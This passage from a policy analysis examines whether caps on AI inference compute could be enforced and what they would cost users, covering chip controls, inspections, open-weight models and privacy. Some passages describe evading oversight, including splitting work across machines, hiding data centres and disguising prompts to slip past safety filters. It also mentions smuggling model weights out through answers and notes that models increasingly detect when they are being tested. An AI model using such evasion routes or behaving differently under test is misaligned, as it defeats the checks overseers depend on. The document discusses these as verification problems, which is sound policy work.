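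So far, though, the published results for this approach are mostly for very small models. Xia and colleagues list a system that proves up to 174 tokens a minute for a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tested the same system, which took an average of 104 seconds to prove 16 tokens for the small version of GPT-2 and 526 seconds for the large one. Longer texts took less time per token, since proving 32 tokens took only about 1.8 times as long as proving 4.

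However, a company called Attestable says it can prove 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights, on a single H100. Xia and colleagues note that the figure comes from the company's own blog and has not been peer reviewed. If it is right, proofs are already fast enough for one person's conversation with a medium-sized model, and Ansari's estimate of five to ten years is too long. Proofs would still be expensive for a commercial service. At two operations per weight, generating 53 tokens a second uses only about 0.3% of the H100's rated speed, and the test handled one conversation at a time, whereas providers usually serve many users from each chip.

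Some checks take less compute than a full proof but give weaker assurance. In the protocol from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, which takes milliseconds, the provider commits to all the model's internal values and then reveals a small sample for the customer to check. This relies on the assumption that different models leave distinguishable internal values, which is less certain than the mathematics behind a full proof. A second company could also repeat a sample of the requests and compare the results, but this works only if the two companies can remove small differences between their machines.

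Enclaves and proofs can assure a customer who fears an inflated bill that a provider did the computation it reported. But a regulator enforcing a cap needs to know that the provider did no other computation, and neither method covers chips left out of the provider's report. To rule out unreported computation, the regulator would need to know about all the provider's chips or use controls built into them.

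### Models that run without a provider

Provider limits do not apply when people run an open-weight model on their own machines. The weights are an ordinary file, and the software that runs them does not report usage to anyone. Ansari treats this as a gap that inference controls cannot close, and would fall back on hardware controls.

People can run a lot of inference on their own hardware. The RTX 4090, a gaming card NVIDIA released in 2022, has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with 32 billion weights at 4 bits each. To generate a token, the card has to read all those weights, about 16 gigabytes, and it can read about a terabyte a second. That limits it to roughly 60 tokens a second in a single conversation, or about 5 million a day. Ord's example of a 10,000-fold increase in inference would turn an answer of 1,000 tokens into 10 million tokens. The card could generate that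 many in about two days, or faster if it worked on several attempts at once.

A small company could do much more. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for a model with 10^12 weights at 8 bits each. At their rated speed, they could generate 160,000 tokens a second from a model with 50 billion active weights. Even at a tenth of that speed, they would produce about 1.4 billion tokens a day, which is more than Anthropic's fourth tier allows a customer. That is enough for about fourteen of Liu and colleagues' longest agent runs, which used 100 million tokens each.

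The gap matters more because the best open models trailed the leading commercial ones by only about four months, according to a May 2026 estimate by Epoch AI, though this average can hide larger differences on particular skills. On hacking tasks, AISI's larger token budget was worth about a year of progress. If open models gain as much from a larger budget, one that is four months behind could outperform a leading model whose provider holds customers to the smaller budget. A cap that applied only to providers would then push the most demanding users, including the most dangerous ones, towards models that nobody monitors.

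A prohibition on training would not solve this problem. Under MIRI's draft, older open models would be among the strongest that anyone could legally run, and providers' limits would apply only to closed models.

Some people who use open models still rent the chips from a cloud provider, which could cap each customer's chip time. But a customer could avoid the cap by buying chips or splitting the work among machines in several places. Ansari describes networks that already split inference across computers owned by different people in different countries, where no owner sees the whole task and no government has authority over all the machines.

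## Can states check that rivals keep to an inference cap?

A treaty that capped inference would have to bind governments that own data centres, can give orders to their AI companies and expect their rivals to cheat. Such a government can run its own models without going through a commercial provider, which is why Ansari rated none of the twenty inference controls adequate against a state. Inspectors would have to start with the chips and the people who work with them.

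*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two checks. Inspectors must confirm that the computing a country declares is what the country says it is and follows the rules. They must also confirm that there is no undeclared computing, whether on known chips or in unknown data centres. A country that wants to cheat will exploit the weaker check, so a scheme is only about as good as that check. The paper deals with projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it applies to Aguirre's rate cap but not to a single clever agent on a few machines.

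### Controls inside the chip

*How to not build AGI* lists five controls that could be part of AI chips. Some of the parts exist already.

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. If the reply arrives two milliseconds after the challenge was sent, the chip can be at most 300 kilometres away, because light covers only 600 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go there and back. Replies to several servers narrow down the area. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and cost under $1 million over several years. The H100's enclave could sign the replies.

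In a stricter version, a chip would slow down or stop if it could not confirm its location. Whoever ran the servers could then disable a chip by refusing to answer its requests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes to reduce this danger by making the requests anonymous and letting chips accept answers from several states' servers.

No chip today has the lists of permitted connections that Aguirre would use to limit the size of a cluster, though the H100 has fast links within small groups. One proposal, which grew out of a request for comment by the US export control bureau, would limit each chip to less than 1 gigabyte a second of communication outside an approved group, or pod. If pods of eight chips trained a model with 50 billion weights, each pod would have to share about 100 gigabytes of updates with the others at every step. That would take at least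 12 seconds at the capped speed and leave the chips idle for much of the time. But a chip generating text from the same model at its rated speed produces only about 10,000 tokens, or 40 kilobytes, a second, so the limit would allow 25,000 times the bandwidth it needs.

Limiting chip networking restricts training a lot but inference hardly at all. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the countries that make the latest chips could require networking limits in all of them to prevent clusters large enough for frontier training.

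Metered licences fit an inference cap better because they count training and inference alike, so nobody has to tell the two apart. Each licence lets a chip do a set amount of computing, after which the chip stops or slows until somebody renews the licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this offline licensing. A licence for 10^21 FLOP would last an H100 just under twelve days at its rated speed. In a version that RAND researchers have described, a chip whose licence runs out falls to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

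The H100 has counters that record its operations, but NVIDIA designed them for finding faults, and anyone with access to the chip's firmware can reach them. A sturdier design would spread about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which would shut down part of it when the licence expires. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use about half a percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Nobody has built a working prototype of this design.

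Aguirre's speed limit, the vaguest of the five, would keep a model from running faster than a set rate. He suggests enforcing it through the list of permitted connections or "by more sophisticated means", which he does not describe. A limit on each chip would not be enough, because an operator could use more chips. A limit on a cluster would again depend on identifying which chips are working together.

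Signed records would prove which code and data, and how much computing, produced a model. Of the controls, this one has the most parts already working. The H100's enclave signs reports with keys that NVIDIA fuses into the chip at the factory, and the chip starts only with signed system software. But the enclave covers one chip at a time, and a large model runs on many. NVIDIA has indicated that later generations will extend its coverage.

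| Control | What current chips have | What is missing | What it would show about inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | A protected area that can sign replies | The network of servers | Where the chips are |
| Permitted connections | Fast links within small groups | Hardware that refuses other links | The size of a tightly linked cluster |
| Metered licences | Counters of operations | Counters that resist the owner, and an authority to issue licences | An upper limit on all computing |
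| Speed limits | Remote locking of features in some processors | A method that works for a whole cluster | The highest possible rate |
| Signed records | Factory keys, secure start-up, signed reports | Cover for large clusters and protection against states | What the declared chips ran |

Aguirre says that the relevant chips already contain the hardware needed for a first version. That seems right for a cooperative company under its own country's law, and his comparison with phones that become useless to thieves fits that case. The hardware may not be enough against a government with a well-equipped laboratory, unlimited time and physical possession of the chip. Baker and colleagues expect that determined attackers could break the present protections, and they add that a state may not trust a rival's chip makers. Insecure chips might have to be replaced, which in practice means waiting for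 a new generation.

In a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that such controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Scher and colleagues use the same report's estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that would hold up against a state that fears being caught. They hope to shorten the rollout that follows by refitting existing chips in one or two years, if inspectors already know where the chips are.

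### Inspectors at the data centre

MIRI's draft agreement would begin monitoring with existing chips. Each country would have 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type, number and connections. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to where they are installed.

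Inspectors at these facilities could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, require operators to declare what the chips are doing, and rerun some of that work to check the declarations. Most of these methods have precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear sites worldwide.

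These methods would give a rough measure of the amount of inference. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed gives the maximum, and power readings show how close to it the chips are running. The methods would show much less about the inference's purpose, because a power meter reads the same whether a model is helping with homework or looking for weaknesses in a rival's software. Inspectors could learn more from declarations and reruns, but only if they could read the requests, and a government is unlikely to show a rival its ministries' prompts. The draft also allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, such as those of intelligence agencies and armed forces, where some of the inference that most worries a rival would take place.

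The draft's methods for telling inference from training do not help verify an inference cap either. With 2025 algorithms, training needs far more bandwidth than inference, so Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, which would let them run models but not train large ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers chips that can only do inference, which it estimates are one to four years away, and warns that owners could easily use some of today's inference chips for training. By leaving a country's chips good only for inference, both methods would let it show that it is not training, but checking a cap requires measuring how much inference those chips do.

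The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a six-page 2025 brief by independent scientists, is more hopeful about measuring it. The Board lists the amount of computing and its division between training and inference among the things that states could verify now or in the near future. It suggests fitting data centres with tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the connections between chips. The Board notes that these devices can prove how much energy a chip used and when it communicated, but nothing about the computation itself. Inspectors would have to infer the split between training and inference from signs such as these, and the brief cites no test of how well they could do so.

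For stronger proof, the Board looks to future chips with a verification mechanism on the path that data and code take through them, and to neutral data centres that rival states build and guard together. It found that experts disagreed on whether chip-based checks between states are feasible. Some thought two years and tens of millions of dollars would bring them to production at scale, while others spoke of "total impossibility". The Board would start with hard-to-falsify records and self-reporting, which for an inference cap means trusting each country's own figures for some years.

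### Why inference is harder to see than training

Inference is harder to inspect than training because it can be split into independent jobs. At the H100's rated speed, a training run that uses 10^25 FLOP in a month needs nearly 4,000 chips, all exchanging updates throughout. The same amount of inference can be a million jobs across a hundred buildings, with no heavy data traffic between them and no set end. An inspector who visits one of the buildings sees about a hundredth of the total.

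Inference also looks like ordinary business. Hundreds of millions of people use AI services, so a country has a legitimate reason to run very large numbers of chips around the clock. A military research programme that ran the same model on the same chips would produce the same readings. Large training runs are harder to pass off as commercial activity, because there are few commercial runs and the draft agreement would require every large one to stop.

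Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because a reinforcement learning run, such as Olmo 3 Think's, consists largely of inference. A site that only generated practice attempts would look like a site that answers customers, and a much smaller job elsewhere could update the weights.

In the best published test of telling workloads apart, researchers trained classifiers on records of power draw, network traffic, and chip and memory use from a computing cluster at MIT. The classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. This is encouraging, but the cluster's users were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers on operators who are. Accuracy also falls when training is spread over several providers. Even without deception, a site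 with 1,000 jobs a week would produce about 50 wrong labels a week if the errors fell evenly, and each would need an explanation that both governments accepted. No published study gives a false-alarm rate for power readings alone.

Training may become more like inference in this respect. Start-ups have already pre-trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. If that works for larger models, inspectors would lose some of the advantage they have in checking training rather than inference.

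### Counting chips, approving models and repeating work

Inspectors who know how many chips a country has can calculate the most inference it can do, so they may not need to see each job. A million H100s can perform at most 10^21 FLOP/s at their rated speed, however the jobs are scheduled. Power readings and licences would narrow the range further. A ceiling on a country's total inference is therefore fairly easy to verify, at least for the chips that inspectors have found.

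Aguirre's cap applies to each linked system rather than to a country as a whole. A country with a million H100s could run ten times as much inference as the cap allows one system if it divided the chips among unrelated services, and counting the chips would not show whether it had. Inspectors would have to trace which agents use results from which others, either by reading the agents' traffic or by trusting a declaration.

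Another approach is to let chips run only approved models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes this among 28 ways to check a ban on AI research. The authorities could list permitted models, list forbidden ones or limit model size. Scher thinks the evidence favours a list of permitted models, because nobody can prove that a model is unable to do dangerous research.

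Such a list would help limit reinforcement learning, because each round changes the weights. A chip that accepted only registered weights could generate the first round of practice attempts but not the second, unless the authority approved the new version. The list would not limit long reasoning, since an approved model could reason about one problem for as long as its owner likes. Scher also doubts that chips could reliably identify a model, given how much of today's hardware and software is proprietary. The nearest precedent, technology meant to stop people from copying films and music, has a poor record.

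Inspectors can check an operator's declarations by rerunning a random sample of the declared work, which takes little computing. If the operator has falsified 1% of its records and inspectors rerun 300 at random, the chance that they catch at least one false record is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. But a language model picks its words partly at random, so rerunning the work may give a different output even when the record is honest.

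*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports a test of one solution. A separate, trusted server reruns the model with the same random numbers and estimates how likely an honest operator would have been to produce each token. The check was meant to catch anyone smuggling out a model's weights by hiding them in its answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four open models tested, it left room to hide information in less than 0.5% of the output, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Stealing a one-terabyte model through ordinary traffic would have taken more than 200 days instead of about one.

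So for models up to that size, a second machine can detect quite small departures from what an operator claims to have run. The test also flags bugs, which an inspector would have to tell apart from fraud. Like enclaves and proofs, it cannot detect work that the operator leaves off the list.

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors look for undeclared work by calculating how much computing the declared jobs needed, estimating from power meters and other sensors how much the chips did, and asking about any difference. Inspectors would need to know how efficiently the chips could have run each job, because an operator could hide secret work by claiming that its declared jobs ran less efficiently than they did. The paper lists estimating that efficiency from the workload and the hardware as an unsolved problem.

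Small errors in the estimate leave room for a lot of inference. If a site has 10,000 H100s running at half their rated speed, a 10% accounting error equals 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That is enough for 50,000 agents to each write 100 tokens per second using a model with 50 billion active weights. A secret training run could also use this unaccounted compute, but it would take months, and its network traffic might reveal it.

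### What a laboratory does with its own models

Bills and rate limits do not cover the researchers inside an AI company, who use its models on the same chips that serve customers.

Subtracting the tokens that customers paid for from the total that a site could have produced gives an upper limit on internal use. This limit is loose, for the reasons above, and it doesn't show what the tokens were used for. Most of Scher's 28 mechanisms focus on that question. They are meant to enforce a ban on research, but they could also help enforce a treaty that limits how much inference a laboratory may use for its own research.

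Automated classifiers could read every prompt, tool call and answer on monitored chips and flag work on forbidden topics. AI companies already screen customers' requests this way. Scher expects it would be easy to add AI research to the forbidden uses but hard to prove to foreign inspectors that the classifier checks everything. Users may also disguise their work, as they do now to get past safety filters. Another AI could screen a company's code and experiment logs and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors would not see trade secrets. That AI would have to be good at spotting violations and hard to trick.

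Other mechanisms are older. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and an AI treaty could similarly place auditors in laboratories. Companies could keep records of meetings, code changes and computing jobs for inspectors to request. Five or more employees from different divisions could also regularly sign a statement that no forbidden work is going on. This would be cheap, but Scher admits it would not stop a highly competent cheat.

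Inspectors could also test the company's models periodically. If the models improved more than the declared work could explain, the company might be doing undeclared work. But nobody can yet reliably predict how much a given amount of computing will improve a model, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Scher treats a surprising score as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

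These measures are much more intrusive than counting chips. A resident foreign auditor might learn commercial or military secrets, and Scher warns that governments could misuse the same tools for surveillance or to suppress legitimate research. To enforce an inference cap, governments would have to accept these intrusions and risks on top of what a training ban already requires, which is much of the reason MIRI left inference uncapped.

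### Data centres that nobody declares

These checks apply only to chips that inspectors have found. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Their owners could use them to test ideas and to run AI agents that do the research.

Large chip clusters are easier to find than small ones. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could readily locate a site with 100,000 H100 chips from its buildings and power supply, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Small sites can still matter. Scher cites a study of the research behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in which about half of the new methods had taken fewer than eight H100s to develop. He knows of no technique that could find every cluster of that size.

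Whistleblowers may reveal violations that sensors miss. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would offer similar rewards, and asylum for informants' families. Like Baker and colleagues, he thinks states could introduce whistleblower programs sooner than any other measure, and he ranks whistleblowing and intelligence gathering as the most likely ways to expose a covert project. An international authority might also demand to inspect a suspicious site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand such inspections, but none has ever used it.

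Whistleblowers are more likely to expose secret training than secret inference. Building a frontier model takes many specialists, any of whom might report it, while running a finished one takes far fewer. Scher points out that once AI systems can do AI research, a secret project will need chips but hardly any experts.

The level of the cap therefore affects verification as well as capabilities. To break Aguirre's cap entirely in secret, a government would have to hide about 100,000 H100s, and satellites and intelligence services would be more likely to notice larger sites. Inspectors could probably enforce a cap that high against a hidden project, but a cap low enough to limit long reasoning would have to cover machines that fit in a single room.

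Better chips and algorithms will shrink the hardware a violator needs, wherever governments set the cap. Baker and colleagues conclude that states probably cannot permanently prevent a given capability from spreading by checking compute. They would use verification to monitor the newest systems while governments prepare defences against them, and would add limits on making and buying chips if those preparations took too long.

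## What would the caps cost ordinary users?

An inference cap could barely affect ordinary users or stop much of what they now do with AI, depending on whose computation it adds together. Aguirre's cap would apply to a single very large linked system. A government could instead limit each user or task, or limit the number of chips and so the total inference available to everyone.

### A cap on one very large system

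Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would affect the public most if a regulator treated a whole commercial service as one system. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. At the limit, a model with 50 billion active weights can produce 10^9 tokens a second, or 8.6 × 10^13 a day. That is about 72,000 tokens a day for each weekly user, enough for 72 answers of 1,000 tokens without reasoning or seven answers with 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

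This figure assumes that every chip runs at its rated speed all day and that reading the users' messages takes no computation. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, a 2026 essay on how much text the world's AI chips could produce, assumes that an ordinary request has 8,000 tokens of input, such as earlier messages and attached files, for 1,000 tokens of output. The chips have to process the input too, so 72,000 tokens cover only eight such requests. Epoch AI fitted its calculations to 111 measured runs of the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, in which the chips reached about 65% of their rated speed for arithmetic and 30% for moving data to and from memory. At 65%, the chips could handle only five of the eight requests.

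A second estimate gives nearly the same answer. Epoch AI calculates that a rack of 72 recent NVIDIA chips can generate about 400,000 tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, a later version, for requests of the same length. About 150 of these racks nominally reach Aguirre's limit if the regulator counts their speed in 4-bit arithmetic. Together they could generate about 4,400 tokens a day for each ChatGPT user.

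Four or five requests a day are enough for casual use. The real allowance would probably be higher, because many weekly users don't use the service every day and a company can answer easy questions with a smaller model. Agents would use up the allowance almost immediately. Epoch AI assumes that each agent request has 25,000 or 128,000 input tokens. Even with perfect efficiency, 72,000 tokens would cover fewer than three of the shorter requests or about half of a longer one, though caching would let the tokens cover more.

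Some services may already be close to the limit. Google recently said it handled 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products. If every token needed a model of 50 billion active weights, that would take 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, though many of those tokens probably come from smaller models. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together handle about 5 billion tokens a second, and the total has been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, a service that uses a tenth of the limit today would reach it in a year.

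If the regulator counted only linked computation, as Aguirre's definitions suggest, a company could divide its service into several systems that don't share results, and its customers would hardly notice. Users would lose only products that need millions of agents working together, which no company seems to sell yet.

### A cap on each user or task

A cap low enough to restrict long reasoning would burden users much more. The table compares several uses with three possible limits per task. The first limit, 27,000 tokens, is 27 times what a plain answer uses. By Ord's rule, that increase is worth about as much as ten times more training compute. The second, one million tokens, is a thousand times what a plain answer uses, the increase Ord gives as an example for a hard mathematics problem. The third, 50 million tokens, is what AISI allowed its hacking agents. The counts include the tokens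 a model reads and ignore caching.

| Use | Tokens | Limit of 27,000 | Limit of 1 million | Limit of 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1,000 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Answer with long reasoning | 10,000 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| One agent request with a medium-length input | 26,000 | Just allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| One agent request with a long input | 129,000 | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed |
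| Usual test budget for one FrontierMath problem | 1 million | Stopped | Just allowed | Allowed |
| Usual test budget for one SWE-Bench Pro task | up to 16 million | Stopped | Mostly stopped | Allowed |
| Longest agent runs in Liu and colleagues' tests | 100 million | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Week-long software task, by AISI's trend | billions | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

The lowest limit would not affect ordinary conversation, including medical conversation, where McFadyen and colleagues found that models had stopped improving by 16,000 tokens. But it would end nearly all use of agents, because an agent that takes two steps with medium-length inputs would already exceed it.

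Programmers would lose the most. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 23 million a day each. Most were probably input tokens, and Epoch AI estimates output at around 1 million tokens a day per employee. Both companies use AI unusually heavily, so these figures are a better guide to where other firms may be heading than to what they do today.

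A daily allowance of 10^20 FLOP per user would not restrict these people's work. It is enough for 10^9 tokens from a model with 50 billion active weights, and the average Meta employee would use about 2% of that even without caching. However, the allowance would also do little to limit long reasoning. An Apple engineer who spent the $300 on the cheaper Kimi K2.6 would get about 25 million output tokens, while Ord's example of a 10,000-fold increase in inference needs only 10 million. A daily limit high enough for this engineer's work would also let anyone else use 10 million tokens on a single question.

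The same conflict arises in mathematics. A law that capped each attempt at $300 would probably have prevented three of GPT-6 Astra's five proofs in Epoch AI's test on unsolved Erdős problems. Ord points out that users can fit inference to the task, using a thousand times the usual amount on one hard problem and no more than usual on everything else. A flat limit per task would prevent this on the hard problems, where it is most valuable.

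Some subscribers already face limits on their use. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reports that OpenAI put ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex under one shared allowance and changed the calculation, so users could run out up to 40% faster. One person on the $20 monthly plan used up a five-hour allowance having ChatGPT analyse two files, then lost a quarter of the next allowance in seven minutes. Another spent a whole allowance in half an hour on simple web programming. These complaints come from a Reddit thread and don't show how common the problem is. The users could buy extra credit for $4, move to a $200 plan or switch to a competitor, but a legal cap that covered each person across all providers would rule out all three.

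### A cap on total capacity

A government could also limit the number of chips and leave companies to decide who uses them. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's 3.4 million Blackwell chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second running a model like Kimi K2.6. Shared equally, that would be between 150,000 and 7 million tokens a month for every person on earth. The range is wide because long inputs take much more computation.

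Epoch AI estimates that demand at current prices is between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. It expects demand to grow about tenfold a year and capacity about 3.4-fold, but stresses that both estimates are very uncertain. If a treaty froze capacity, the high estimate of demand would be twice the high estimate of supply after one year. MIRI's draft agreement would allow slightly more than a freeze. Scher and colleagues say its optional limits on chip production should let owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses. That would still be much slower than the growth in capacity that Epoch AI expects.

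Prices would rise until demand fell to match supply. Even without a cap, renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost 60% more in autumn 2026 than a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Suppliers were also asking for multi-year contracts and larger deposits, and some start-ups turned to unreliable providers with poor security. In an ordinary shortage, high prices eventually lead suppliers to add capacity. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. A legal cap would block that response, so prices would stay high and the owners of existing chips would profit.

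Providers also ration, and the current shortage gives some idea of who loses first. kv.by's Russian-language article *DeepSeek ввела лимиты для бесплатных пользователей* reports that DeepSeek ran short of computing capacity in the autumn of 2026. The company gave free users a daily quota, limited each request to about 40,000 characters and stopped them from reopening conversations that had been idle for a week. Developers who paid for API access kept their service under separate limits, at half price in quiet hours.

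Large customers face limits too. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because it could not supply enough computing, and that Meta told its staff to conserve tokens. Projects within a company also compete for the same chips. Google cut the computing available to one of the researcher Noam Shazeer's teams in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI soon afterwards.

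If a treaty left the market to allocate the limited compute, free users would probably be served last. Governments could reserve capacity for hospitals or schools, but then officials would decide which uses of AI deserve chips.

Epoch AI does not expect a compute shortage to shut out everyday users. It expects the largest models to become expensive and go mainly to work such as programming, while other people move to smaller models, which it expects to match today's best before long. That outcome depends partly on research into more efficient chips and training methods, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists as restricted.

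MIRI's draft would still allow some ways of running a model more cheaply, because it exempts methods that leave the weights unchanged. One is speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2, but thinks most major providers already do it. Under the draft, users would get some further savings from better software but few from better chips.

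### How much would users lose under "Tool AI"?

Aguirre argues that people can have nearly everything they want from AI without AGI or superintelligence. "Engineering the future", a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, proposes "Tool AI", meaning AI that stays under human control. The safest tools have at most one of three properties: autonomy, generality and high capability. An auction bot is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, a small language model is general but not very capable or autonomous, and AlphaGo is highly capable but narrow. Systems with two of the properties would remain legal but face stricter rules. Only systems that combine all three at a high level would be prohibited.

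He concludes that "we may lose surprisingly little", for three reasons. People have barely begun to use what current systems can do. Many of the most capable systems, such as those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, are narrow and need far less computation than his caps allow. And scientists with good tools can do much of what a superhuman scientist might do, though more slowly. He accepts that cures for diseases would arrive later and calls this "a real cost". But he thinks almost everyone would still benefit from a technology that arrived late and safe, whereas rushing it could end in catastrophe.

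"Almost everyone" leaves out the people who would die during the delay. How much their loss should count depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and the chapter doesn't estimate that likelihood or the length of the delay.

Aguirre's view does hold up well for his inference cap, though. The most expensive Erdős proof cost $1,384, which buys about 23 million output tokens at Claude Opus 4.7's prices. A system at his rate limit, running at its rated speed, could write that many in a fraction of a second. A mathematician who spends days on a proof with an AI, or a programmer whose agent rewrites a large program overnight, would not notice the cap. They would notice his other rules sooner. An agent that can take on week-long projects in any field is general, fairly capable and increasingly autonomous, so it may need a licence. Aguirre also wants strong restrictions on releasing powerful models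 publicly, which would affect people who prefer to run AI on their own machines.

His training cap of 10^27 FLOP could matter more to users than the inference cap. If a model released after his 2025 proposal exceeds the training cap, its users would lose access to it on the day the rule took effect.

MIRI makes a more concrete promise by allowing people to keep running existing models. A company that used GPT-6 Astra for programming or mathematics before the agreement could keep doing so, with as much inference as it could pay for. Scher and colleagues would also let the authorities make exceptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The restrictions on research would not cover narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation.

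Users would mostly lose future improvements. AISI estimates that the length of the hacking tasks models can finish doubles every 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold gain each year. Under an agreement that lasted decades, users would miss most of these gains, though better scaffolding could still improve old models. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up beneficial abilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They accept this because they think the alternative is a serious risk of human extinction.

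### Privacy

The caps differ in how much a regulator would have to know about individual users. Inspectors can enforce a limit on total capacity by counting chips, without any information about users' requests. To enforce a limit on linked systems, they must trace connections between agents, but only in installations large enough to approach the cap. A limit on each user requires them to identify every customer reliably and count the tokens each one uses, but not to read the text. A limit on each task requires someone to decide whether a new request continues an earlier one, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without reading both.

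The tightest caps are therefore also the most intrusive. Ansari notes that monitoring queries, unlike monitoring training runs, directly affects users' privacy, and that the law on monitoring inference has fallen behind the technology. Providers already keep some records. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for 30 days, though approved customers can arrange for it to keep none. Google's Vertex AI keeps its logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain powerful models. To check whether a company had split one long task into many short ones, a regulator would need such logs from every provider, and would probably have to abolish the option of keeping none.

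Limits on what people do with their own computers would go further still. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines, and write that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". They therefore argue for restricting research now, so that consumer machines never become dangerous enough to need monitoring. Their objection to monitoring applies equally to a low cap on each task, because one gaming card can generate 10 million tokens in about two days, so enforcing the cap would mean monitoring consumer machines.

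Central control of computing might also lead to abuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian government could misuse centralised chips and the tracking of researchers. They reply that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in one to ten people. They suggest shared control between countries, narrow legal powers and openness about how officials use those powers. These safeguards are more plausible for an authority that counts chips than for one that keeps a record of every user's questions.

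### Safety testing

An inference cap could also make AI systems harder to test, because testers need many tokens to learn what a model could do for someone willing to pay for them. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models up to 30 million tokens for each of 100 programming tasks, a maximum of 18 billion tokens. At 10^11 FLOP per token, that is 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, which would take one user eighteen days under a cap of 10^20 FLOP a day. If the law also limited each task to one million tokens, nobody could legally test what a model does with 30 million, although a criminal could still run an open-weight copy with that many.

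Lawmakers could exempt testing. MIRI's draft already allows exceptions to its training limits for safety evaluations, but a similar exception for inference would be easy to abuse, because a company could describe much of its research on new abilities as testing. An official list of approved testers would prevent that but would disadvantage independent researchers and universities, which find many of the faults in commercial models. Under a cap on total capacity, testers could use any compute budget they liked but would have to outbid commercial customers for the chips.

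### Richer and poorer users

Inference scaling has made money matter more to the quality of AI that a person can get. Ord recalls that everyone could once get the same AI assistance for about a dollar a day. OpenAI then began charging ten times as much for the version that used the most inference. The gap has since widened. An Apple engineer who spends $300 on each of 21 working days uses $6,300 of tokens a month, more than 300 times the price of a ChatGPT Plus subscription.

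This supports a cap on each user, which would limit what wealth can buy, but the cap would have to be low to have much effect. At Epoch AI's ratio of 25 input tokens per output token, the Apple engineer's 5 million output tokens from Claude would come with 125 million input tokens. The total is about 13% of an allowance of 10^9 tokens. A cap low enough to close the gap with the $20 subscriber would stop most professional programming with agents.

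Lowering the ceiling doesn't by itself help poorer users either. They would gain only if providers used the spare chips to serve them more cheaply, which is likely when capacity is short and less likely when chips are idle. Rich users could also buy their own hardware, since the cap would cover only providers. A cap on total capacity would instead make access less equal, because it would raise the price of inference and the richest users would buy what was left.

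### Moving computing towards users

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, would protect the inference that the public uses. Its 2026 report responds to a July letter in which over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI research. Under the report's definition of pacing, government and industry would first identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, policy would then encourage it to move computing and staff from that research to safety research, protection against AI's harms, inference for customers, or new applications.

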